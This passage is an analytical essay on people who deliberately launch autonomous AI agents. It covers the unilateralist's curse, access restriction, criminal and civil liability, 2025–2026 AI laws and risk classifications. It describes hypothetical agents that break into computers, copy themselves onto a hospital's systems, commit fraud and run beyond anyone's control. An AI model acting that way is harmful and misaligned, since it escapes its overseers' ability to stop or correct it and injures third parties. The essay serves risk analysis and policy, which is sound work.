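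The group in this model goes wrong even though no member is selfish or biased towards acting. Its decision follows the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high even when the average is about right. Kilcher's estimate may have been too high in this way. He argued that GPT-4chan had research value, partly because it scored slightly better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. The Gradient pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so the slightly better score probably meant GPT-4chan's answers were closer to random.

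The curse applies to launchers who care about the results but misjudge them. They include people who want to free an AI they believe is suffering, successionists who think they are acting for the greater good, and people who would release an agent to repair other people's computers, as Welchia's author did with a worm. The curse also applies to some reckless launchers, but not to those who don't think about the harm, because they aren't estimating anything.

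### People who are not mistaken

Someone who wants mass death and launches an agent to cause it has made no error about the value of the action, at least by their own lights. For such people a simpler formula is enough. If each of n people with access has an independent chance p of launching maliciously, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in 100 million. If a million people have access, the chance of at least one malicious launch is about 1 percent. With 100 million people it is 63 percent, and with a billion it is almost certain. The expected number of launchers is n × p, or 0.01, 1 and 10 in these three cases.

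The two formulas have the same form because nothing happens only if everybody holds back. But p means something different in each, and it responds differently to information. If researchers show convincingly that an agent could kill millions of people, well-meaning launchers will lower their estimates and p will fall. The same finding might raise p among people who want to kill millions. Publishing evidence of danger is therefore a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it could make malicious launches more likely.

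### Would cutting access a thousandfold cut the risk as much?

In his FAQ, Bengio asks experts for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford (A), that somebody would then intentionally give it a catastrophic goal (B), that somebody would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences would protect us anyway (D). He multiplies them as follows:

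PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

He then remarks in brackets that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much".

Whether that is true depends on the expected number of launchers before the restriction.

| Expected launchers (n × p) | Chance of a launch | Chance with 1,000 times fewer people | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
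| 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% | 995 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% | 632 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

When n × p is small, the chance of at least one launch is nearly equal to n × p, so dividing n by 1,000 divides the risk by nearly 1,000. But if n × p is as large as 10,000, the same cut leaves ten expected launchers, and a launch is still likely.

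Bengio's claim holds up fairly well for malicious launchers. An expert who puts PB at 50 percent implicitly expects about 0.7 launchers, and a thousandfold restriction would cut the risk from malicious launchers by a factor of about 720. Even an expert who answers 90 percent should expect a factor of about 390. That is less than "almost as much", but few safety measures reduce risk by anywhere near that factor.

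The arithmetic looks worse for reckless launchers, whom statement C would cover. Many people already start agents carelessly, and if many of them would do the same with a superhuman AI, n × p could be in the thousands. Restricting access might still work, but having fewer careless users wouldn't be enough. The restrictions would mainly have to lower p, for instance by requiring training and supervision, as Bengio wants.

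However, Bengio's formula counts the defences only once for all launches, when defenders could stop some and miss others. If each launch has an independent chance q of getting past them, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p × q)^n, which depends mainly on n × p × q. With 1,000 expected launchers, each having one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, the risk is about 1 percent, and a thousandfold cut in access would reduce it almost a thousandfold. So cutting access can reduce the risk almost proportionally even when many people would launch, if nearly all the launches would fail.

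All of this assumes that the people who lose access are typical. Malicious people will presumably try harder than others to keep it, by stealing a model or lying on an application form, so p could rise among those who remain. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues similarly that withholding a model's open weights delays only the people who have no other route to a comparable model. In Commey's mathematical model, restriction gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey stresses that this doesn't make open release the better choice, because other factors, such as opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, can outweigh that advantage.

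A developer can partly avoid the problem by restricting attackers but not defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can either release a new model to everyone or give it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. Giving defenders the head start was the better choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations, depending on the AI model, with the highest share for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The result depends on keeping attackers out, which is harder to ensure as the list of trusted defenders grows.

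Timing matters more than any of these refinements, because a developer can limit n only before publishing the weights. By the time Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, other people had already copied it. frzr-labs, which later rebuilt GPT-4chan on a newer model as *Yotsuba*, gave access only to researchers and safety teams whose credentials it could check. Kilcher could have done much the same by asking people to email him for access.

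### Remedies, and whom they could bind

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become more reluctant to act alone, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can do this in several ways.

People can share what they know before anyone acts. If they still disagree, they can vote or let one person decide. That person can be chosen by lottery or by an arbitrary rule such as "the tallest person decides", which Bostrom and colleagues mention without expecting anyone to adopt it. A lottery removes the curse because the decision no longer goes to whoever is most optimistic. The chances for a group of five, with the same normal errors as before, are as follows.

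| Rule | Harmful action (value −1) goes ahead | Good action (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | almost 100% |
| One person, chosen by lottery, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

Voting is clearly better than a lottery if people can organise it. In *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list post, Sandberg (2012) gave rough figures for the average loss from bad decisions across both good and bad actions. Letting one person decide loses about half as much as letting five people each act on their own judgement, and a majority vote loses about an eighth as much. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, admitted disliking the conclusion because he would rather be "striking out gloriously individually".

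People who can't communicate can still raise their own standards. Each person should ask what the action is probably worth if theirs is the highest estimate in the group, because only then does their decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a group whose members all do this, assuming that good and bad actions are equally common. For four people, the estimate needed to act rises from above 0 to above 1. This cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from about 50 percent to 9 percent, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

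A person can also imagine a vote among everyone able to take the action and follow the likely result. This is the most practical remedy for someone working alone. Kilcher could have tried it, since The Gradient reported that messages on his Discord server show he expected AI ethics researchers to object. But the result depends on who counts as a voter, and a successionist might want to include AIs that don't exist yet. In Kilcher's case, AI researchers on Twitter were generally critical, while users of the programmers' forum Hacker News mostly approved.

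Consulting others before a release helps only if someone is prepared to say no. Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he released the model. One of its employees said afterwards that the company should probably have asked him to wait until it had better safeguards.

Real votes and lotteries work best in small groups whose members know each other, so they don't suit deliberate launches, where nobody has a list of the people who could carry one out. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. The companies able to publish the weights of a very capable model are closer to this case, since there are perhaps a dozen of them. They could conceivably vote on whether to publish,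 before thousands of people could download the model and each decide whether to launch it.

None of these remedies constrains someone who refuses to follow them. The principle of conformity is meant for people who care about the common good and realise that others could take the same action. Malicious launchers don't care about the common good, and many reckless ones don't realise that others could do the same. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to existing laws and customs, and laws can be enforced against the unwilling. But they note that national laws can recreate the curse among countries, because the country most optimistic about an activity is the one most likely to permit it.

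### Objections to the curse

Real people's errors are not independent, because people read the same articles and share the same blind spots, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. If the errors were identical, the chance that at least one of twenty people acts would fall from 97 percent to 16, the same as for one person. With a correlation of one half, it would be about 65 percent, so the curse would be weaker but still quite strong. Shared errors also make voting less useful, because if a wave of enthusiasm for AI agents raises everyone's estimates, the majority will be wrong too.

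Independence is equally doubtful for malicious launchers. A new open-weight model might prompt many of them to act in the same week, or hardly anyone might want to do this. If there is a 50 percent chance that no such person exists, the risk can't exceed 50 percent, however large n becomes.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse comes from naivety. One person's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so a rational person decides as if everyone else has held back. That would mean the others had seen evidence against acting, so the rational person holds back too, even without knowing what anyone else thinks. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational people but doubt that humans reason this way. People who don't can still take it as a warning when an action has been possible for years and nobody has taken it. Whoever made ChaosGPT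 had no such warning, because Auto-GPT had come out only six days earlier.

A more serious worry is that people acting alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes its title from this view of history. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imaginary vote in Ellsberg's case could include the public as well as officials. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted in an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that it was embarrassing that their principle implied Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggested that past societies were so hostile to dissent that the curse may have been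 a useful correction.

That reply is reasonable for science and whistleblowing, but it matters less here. Ellsberg's leak was also irreversible, but the harm it could do was limited. An autonomous agent that nobody can stop might do far more harm than any single launch could do good, so even a good record for people who acted alone would not justify launching one.

The objection about good releases is stronger. The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Requiring every developer to agree before anyone publishes a model would stop many useful releases, including ones that help defenders. Bostrom and colleagues also warned that conformity can help powerful groups coordinate against everyone else. AI companies would have a commercial interest in agreeing that their competitors' models are too dangerous to publish.

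In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of enormous harm, and says future AI involves all three. By contrast, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. By this standard, most open-weight releases don't need anyone's consent, and GPT-4chan probably needed only a form for researchers to fill in. Releasing an agent that can copy itself is different, because there is no later trial to catch the mistake.

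## Who is responsible, from the Morris trial to the AI laws of 2025 and 2026

Courts can punish even people who ignore every voluntary rule. The closest precedent for a deliberate launch is the trial of Robert Morris, whose 1988 worm copied itself far more often than he had planned. A jury convicted him, although prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to cause damage.

### What the court decided about intent

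Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act then applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby damaged information or kept authorised people from using the computer, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" covered the damage as well as the access, and that prosecutors should therefore have had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers.

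The Second Circuit rejected this in 1991. The judges didn't think the wording alone settled the matter, so they looked at the law's history. The 1984 version used the word "knowingly" twice, before the access and before the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. According to a Senate report, Congress wanted to protect people who get into someone else's files by accident, which is a concern about access, not damage. Morris could point to a House report that described the new offence as "malicious damage", but the judges gave such passages little weight.

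Morris also claimed that he had only exceeded the access he already had, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail to other machines on the network. The judges replied that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other people's computers, rather than using the program to send mail. His worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

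Morris did not go to prison. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. The Ninth Circuit later reached the same conclusion about intent in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), as Kerr notes in the New York University Law Review.

Someone who tells an agent to spread through other people's computers, and later says they never meant any harm, is therefore in much the same position as Morris. Congress has since rewritten the offence so that intent affects the penalty. The current act distinguishes between intentional damage, damage caused recklessly by a deliberate break-in, and any other damage that results from one. A first offence of the last kind carries at most a year in prison, whereas intentional damage can bring ten years, or life if someone dies. Not intending harm can shorten the sentence of someone who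 meant to break in, but it is still no defence.

The *Morris* decision is much less useful against a launcher who didn't intend any break-ins. Morris designed his worm to enter strangers' computers, but an agent instructed to earn money might guess a password without being told to, and its launcher could truthfully say that they intended only to start the agent. A prosecutor would then have to show that the launcher expected and wanted break-ins, or find a different charge.

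### Four routes to liability, tried on one agent

Suppose a launcher called Nora downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and runs it in a harness on a rented server. She tells the agent to earn money and stay running, gives it a wallet containing $200, and deletes her password to the server. She never tells it to break the law. Within a month, the agent has sold fake concert tickets and copied itself onto a hospital's computers, which slow down so badly that a patient dies.

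Nora probably lacks the intent that fraud or intentional killing requires. Many American states base their definitions of intent on the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law. Under it, a person acts purposely if the result is their aim and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. Nora wanted income, and she may have hoped it would come from freelance programming. Her position would be worse if she had seen the ticket sales and let the agent continue. Courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. Deleting the password could count as such avoidance, but only if she already suspected that the agent would cheat people.

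If she didn't, the ticket fraud may have no culprit. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't have a guilty mind, so if the human involved had no intent, nobody is guilty of a crime that requires it.

Recklessness fits Nora better. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. By late 2026 Nora could have read about agents that copied themselves and obtained credentials without permission, and she had removed the training that might have made her agent refuse. If a prosecutor could prove she was aware of the danger, the patient's death might be manslaughter. The Model Penal Code also makes it an offence to recklessly risk a catastrophe by fire, explosives or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". That wording could cover a dangerous enough agent before it had hurt anyone, although no AI case seems to have tested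 it.

Because awareness counts against a launcher, one who studied the risks is, oddly, more culpable than one who never thought about them. The latter may have been only negligent, meaning that they failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Negligence is seldom a crime, but it is the usual basis for a civil claim.

The best-known test for negligence comes from a case about something left unattended. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

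B < P × L

Suppose a spending limit and a weekly check would cost Nora $500 a year in time and fees, and an unsupervised agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, more than the precautions cost, so she should have taken them. Jurors rarely do this calculation, and for a new kind of agent nobody knows the probability of damage. But a way to switch the agent off costs so little that leaving it out looks careless on almost any estimate of that probability.

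The hospital patient's family would also have to show that the launch was careless because it risked this kind of harm. They could point to what the WannaCry worm did to British hospitals. The ticket buyers might find a negligence claim harder, because American courts often refuse such claims when the only loss is financial.

Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many judges follow, says that people who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

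Nora's agent would probably fail the test today, because many people run agents and a small one is unlikely to injure anyone physically. Her case would be weaker if a court described her activity more narrowly, as starting an agent that nobody can stop, since few people do that. As agents improve, the danger will be easier to show, but if unstoppable agents also become popular, the activity may start to count as common. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI.

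The law on wild animals may be a better comparison than the law on explosives. The owner of an escaped tiger generally pays for the injuries it causes, even if the fence was good, because people know that tigers are dangerous and nobody has to keep one. A launcher who removes an agent's safety training and off switch has even less excuse than an owner who tried to keep the tiger contained.

### People who supplied the model and the tools

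Nora didn't build most of what she used. A company trained the model and published its weights, and a programmer she has never met wrote the harness. The patient's family would have good reason to sue the company, because it probably has far more money than Nora.

They would have to prove that publishing the model made a difference. If Nora could have downloaded an equally good model elsewhere, the company can argue that the patient would have died anyway. It can also argue that it shouldn't pay for what a stranger chose to do after removing the model's safeguards. That argument is weaker if the company knew how easily people could remove them, because a supplier can still be liable for misuse it could have foreseen.

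Charging the company as Nora's accomplice would be even harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies that the group had used. The US Supreme Court ruled for the companies because they had offered the group the same service they offered everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. A company that publishes a general-purpose model for millions of people is in a similar position.

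The harness author may be more exposed to liability than the company, depending on what the harness is for. A general harness has many ordinary uses. Someone who publishes a tool for agents that copy themselves and need no operator, as Automaton's developer described that project, would find it much harder to claim surprise when an agent does so. But such authors are often individuals who give their work away, which limits what a victim could recover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

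### Which AI laws apply to an individual

Most of the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 concern large developers. The main exception is California's AB 316. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to civil cases, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It would cover Nora, the company and anyone who published a version of the model without refusals.

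No defendant had yet won with that defence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Air Canada had tried a similar one in a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

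Business groups worried that AB 316 would also keep out evidence about what the AI did and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The final text allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Nora could still argue that nobody could have predicted the hospital's trouble, or that the hospital had neglected its security. AB 316 removes one excuse but doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before. It would matter most to people like the operator of the coding agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, if they were identified and sued in California.

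SB 53, also from California, has applied since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

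The definition fits the results of a deliberate launch quite well. It includes cyberattacks by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight", and acts that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human committed them. But the duty to assess these risks falls on the developer. Somebody who downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further doesn't become a frontier developer, because they haven't used the required computing power themselves. A developer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, whereas reporting is optional for a launcher.

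Under SB 53, making a model's weights available for others to copy and modify counts as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases them. The law doesn't forbid the release. It may not cover smaller models at all, and companies probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations to train the small open-weight models that copied themselves in laboratories. In its findings, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

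New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't apply yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't regulate ordinary users as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

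Illinois has passed a comparable law that starts in 2027. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable for companies with reputations and compliance departments, but transparency rules do little about someone who has already downloaded a model. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), senators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

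The EU AI Act covers more people on paper. It applies to deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when their use is purely personal and non-professional. A person who launches an agent for a joke could rely on that exemption, but Nora might not qualify because she wanted to make money. Still, most deployer obligations concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent with a general instruction to earn money isn't obviously one of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, and launching an autonomous agent isn't among them, though the ban on harmful manipulation might cover some of what Nora's agent did.

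The act also exempts most AI systems released under open-source licences, which probably helps the author of a free harness. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most other parts of the act followed in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

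| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it apply to an individual launcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | In force | Yes, if they intended a break-in or the damage |
| AB 316 (California) | In force | Yes, if somebody sues them |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No, only to frontier developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, only to frontier developers |
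| AI Act (EU) | Partly in force | Rarely, and a purely personal user has no deployer duties |

None of these laws makes it an offence to start an agent without keeping a way to stop it. Legislators could create such an offence, much as they punish drunk driving whether or not the driver hits anybody. They would have to define effective control precisely enough for a court to apply, which is difficult when a person can switch an agent off but doesn't notice the harm until hours later.

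### Finding out which agent did it

None of these laws helps until investigators connect the harm to a person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard this could be with an example set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent approved the connection, but no company recognises its identifier, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

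Arbel and colleagues separate two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals, so that a court could punish the agent itself by taking its money or computing power. They think thin identity won't be enough, because agents will make many decisions that no human reviews. By contrast, the legal scholar Jack Balkin thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans.

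Thin identity seems much more important for a deliberate launch, because someone knowingly started the agent and the difficulty is finding them after it has moved to other machines. Thick identity becomes useful once the launcher has disappeared or died and there is nobody else to pressure.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AIs run. It would act through a digital certificate, and any contract or payment without it would have no legal effect. Every certified action could then be traced to an owner. An A-corp that harmed people could lose the money and computing power its AIs needed, which would give those AIs a reason to avoid causing harm and to keep out other AIs with different goals.

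This scheme is almost ideally suited to an agent told to earn money and stay running, since losing money and computing power would frustrate both goals. But the agent has to operate within the scheme. Nora could decline to register hers, and an agent that takes payment in cryptocurrency and runs on stolen machines has little need for enforceable contracts. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. A mandate could hinder unregistered agents if banks and cloud companies refused to serve them. It would probably work better on a business agent whose owner had become careless than on a worm.

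### The responsibility gap

A person can be legally liable for a harm without being morally to blame for it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame for what an autonomous machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. He concluded that, since society is unlikely to give up such machines, they will cause some harms for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

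In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine that did makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow argued that using such weapons is unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths.

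A deliberate launch seems to close most of this gap. Nora couldn't control her agent when it entered the hospital, but she could have decided not to start it, or kept the password. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but we blame him because he was sober when he began drinking with his car keys in his pocket. Sparrow's comparison with parents also fails here. Parents stop being responsible because their children become responsible for themselves, but nobody takes over responsibility from the launcher of an agent that can't be blamed for anything.

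Responsibility is less clear when the launcher could not have foreseen the harm. A launcher can be responsible for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular victim, as a person who fires a gun into a crowd is. But some harms are so strange that nobody would have foreseen even the kind. If Nora's agent bought so many cheap chemicals to resell that a distant factory ran short and exploded, it would seem harsh to blame her for the deaths.

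Nora could have foreseen that her agent might do things she couldn't predict. Unpredictability excuses a person who had good reason to think they understood a machine, but it is a poor excuse for Nora, who chose an agent because it would find its own methods and then gave up the means to correct it. She is blameworthy for taking the risk, though perhaps no more so than someone who launched an identical agent that happened to harm nobody. Courts usually treat those two people very differently, and it is hard to say that either deserves the treatment they get.

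Nora also didn't intend any harm. She presumably wouldn't have been disappointed if the agent had made money honestly, whereas a launcher who wanted mass death would regard a harmless agent as a failure. Philosophers who defend the doctrine of double effect hold that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible where aiming at it would be wrong, but only if there is a good enough reason to accept the side effect. A surgeon has such a reason for causing foreseen pain, but a little extra income doesn't justify accepting foreseen fraud and break-ins. Intention greatly affects how badly we think of the launcher, but it doesn't decide whether they are responsible.

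Responsibility is even harder to assign because the company that trained the model, the developer who wrote the harness and the hospital that left a flaw unrepaired also contributed. Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each can blame the others. Courts can divide the damages, for instance by making Nora pay 70 percent and the hospital 30. But blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent, because two people who knowingly do something terrible together can each be fully to blame.

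"Somebody else would have launched a similar agent anyway" is also a bad excuse for a launcher, even though it could be true when thousands of people are able to do so. A thief is still guilty if the door was open and other thieves were nearby. The argument has some force for the company if it published a model no better than those already available, because it had legitimate reasons to publish and holding back might have protected nobody.

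The gap is therefore widest for people who didn't knowingly launch anything, such as the homeowner who tapped "yes" to a faster connection. It could also reopen over time. If an agent hurts someone after rewriting its own tools for ten years, the launcher's choice still explains why the agent exists, but does less to explain that particular harm.

### Whom punishment can deter

Punishment may not change what people do, even when we know whom to blame. In the simplest economic model, a person is deterred if the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds what they expect to gain. If Nora expects $5,000 from her agent and has a one in 100 chance of being caught, only a fine above $500,000 would deter her. Courts rarely impose fines that large on individuals, so raising the chance of catching them is usually more practical. If cloud companies checked their customers' identities,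 people who launch agents on rented servers would be easier to catch. The checks would help less with agents on a launcher's own hardware, and hardly at all with copies on stolen machines.

A launcher without much money is also hard to deter with civil claims. Suppose Nora owns $50,000 and her agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but she can lose only what she has, so her expected cost is $50. A $1,000 safeguard would be well worth it for everybody else, but it would cost her more than it could save her. The owner of an A-corp with few assets would have the same incentive, unless the law required insurance. Compulsory insurance could work for registered agents, because an insurer would charge more for one that nobody can switch off. Prison doesn't depend on a launcher's wealth, but it requires a criminal charge, which is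 hardest to prove against people who say they expected no harm.

Courts cannot deter someone who expects to die in the catastrophe. Guy Bartkus died in his own attack, and a successionist who thinks a launch would serve the greater good may be willing to go to prison for it. If the attempt succeeds completely, there may be no court left to try the launcher. The law is useful against these people only before the launch. Police can arrest someone for attempting or conspiring to commit a crime, but they may have very little evidence to notice, because preparing an agent looks much like ordinary programming. A helper or a host who still has something to lose may be easier to deter than the launcher.

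Punishment should work best on reckless launchers, who are also the most numerous. Most have jobs and savings and no wish to hurt anyone. A few well-publicised judgments might persuade many of them to keep a password and check on their agents. But a launcher who expects a long sentence may say nothing and hope that nobody traces the agent. Even Robert Morris's instructions for stopping his worm went out anonymously. Legislators could encourage launchers to come forward by promising much lighter sentences to those who report an escaped agent at once and help to stop it. SB 53 already provides for a channel for the public to report critical incidents, but it offers no such leniency.

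## Misuse, misalignment or a third category

A court could convict Nora without deciding whether her agent's conduct was misuse or misalignment. People who study AI risk usually start with that question, because they choose remedies to match the answer. They disagree about how to classify a deliberate launch, and Dan Hendrycks has co-written two papers that classify it differently.

### Where published classifications put it

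By 2019 many analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious, and accidents as AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. It adds a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings so that harm becomes more likely even if nobody misuses it and nothing fails.

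Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that analysts who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They don't discuss deliberate launches, but a malicious one would presumably be misuse. If someone tells an agent to earn money and it defrauds people, the case may be both misuse and an accident, because the launcher may have acted unethically and the agent has behaved in an unintended way. The last step is also ambiguous in a deliberate launch, because the last human step is the launcher's decision, while the last step overall is something the agent does, perhaps months later.

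"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks et al., 2023) sorts risks by whether their cause is intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI. Deliberately launching an autonomous AI is intentional, so it falls under malicious use. "Rogue AIs" is a separate category for systems that escape control through their own flawed goals or deception. The two categories overlap, because the malicious use chapter warns that people could intentionally create rogue AIs. The label "malicious" also doesn't fit everyone in that chapter, which includes well-intentioned people who want chatbots to become autonomous.

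Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang sorted threats by whether they come from rival states, terrorists or AI systems themselves. The terrorism section covers people who use AI to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure. AI agents that people deliberately release are under loss of control, along with gradual dependence on automation and AI research that advances faster than its safeguards. Both placements are reasonable, because the 2023 paper classifies harms by who caused them, while the 2025 paper classifies threats by what people would have to fight.

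*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is closer to the 2025 view. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that malicious people could deliberately give an AI undesirable goals and that well-meaning developers could do so by mistake. After that, they treat the two cases alike because people may be unable to control the AI in either case.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts loss of control under malfunctions, although it says an AI might undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to. It seems odd to call that a malfunction when the AI is doing what someone built or told it to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* avoids the problem by treating loss of control as a range from accidental to intentional, and it names the deliberate release of highly agentic AI as one cause. It also reports credible fears that some AI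 systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources the code lists include misalignment, self-replication and power-seeking, but not a person who releases an agent on purpose. A company that only worked through the list could overlook this case.

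*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. It has separate areas for mistakes, where the AI doesn't know that its actions will do harm, and for structural risks.

If someone downloads a company's model and tells it to kill people, and it obeys, that is misuse. On a literal reading it is also misalignment, because the model knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't want. If the person who launches the model also trained it, the case is neither, because the developer wanted the harm. This probably wouldn't trouble Shah and colleagues, who say that their areas overlap and leave gaps. They chose the areas because measures against bad people differ from measures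 against bad AIs.

*Signals in the Noise* excludes malicious use because there "the AI is a tool, and the threat actor is human". Loss of control, by contrast, involves AI systems acting outside human direction. A deliberately launched agent could count as malicious use when its launcher types in a goal one evening, then as loss of control by the next morning, when nobody is directing it.

| Source | Main categories | Where a deliberate launch goes |
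|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accidents, structure | Not discussed; probably misuse if malicious |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Malicious use |
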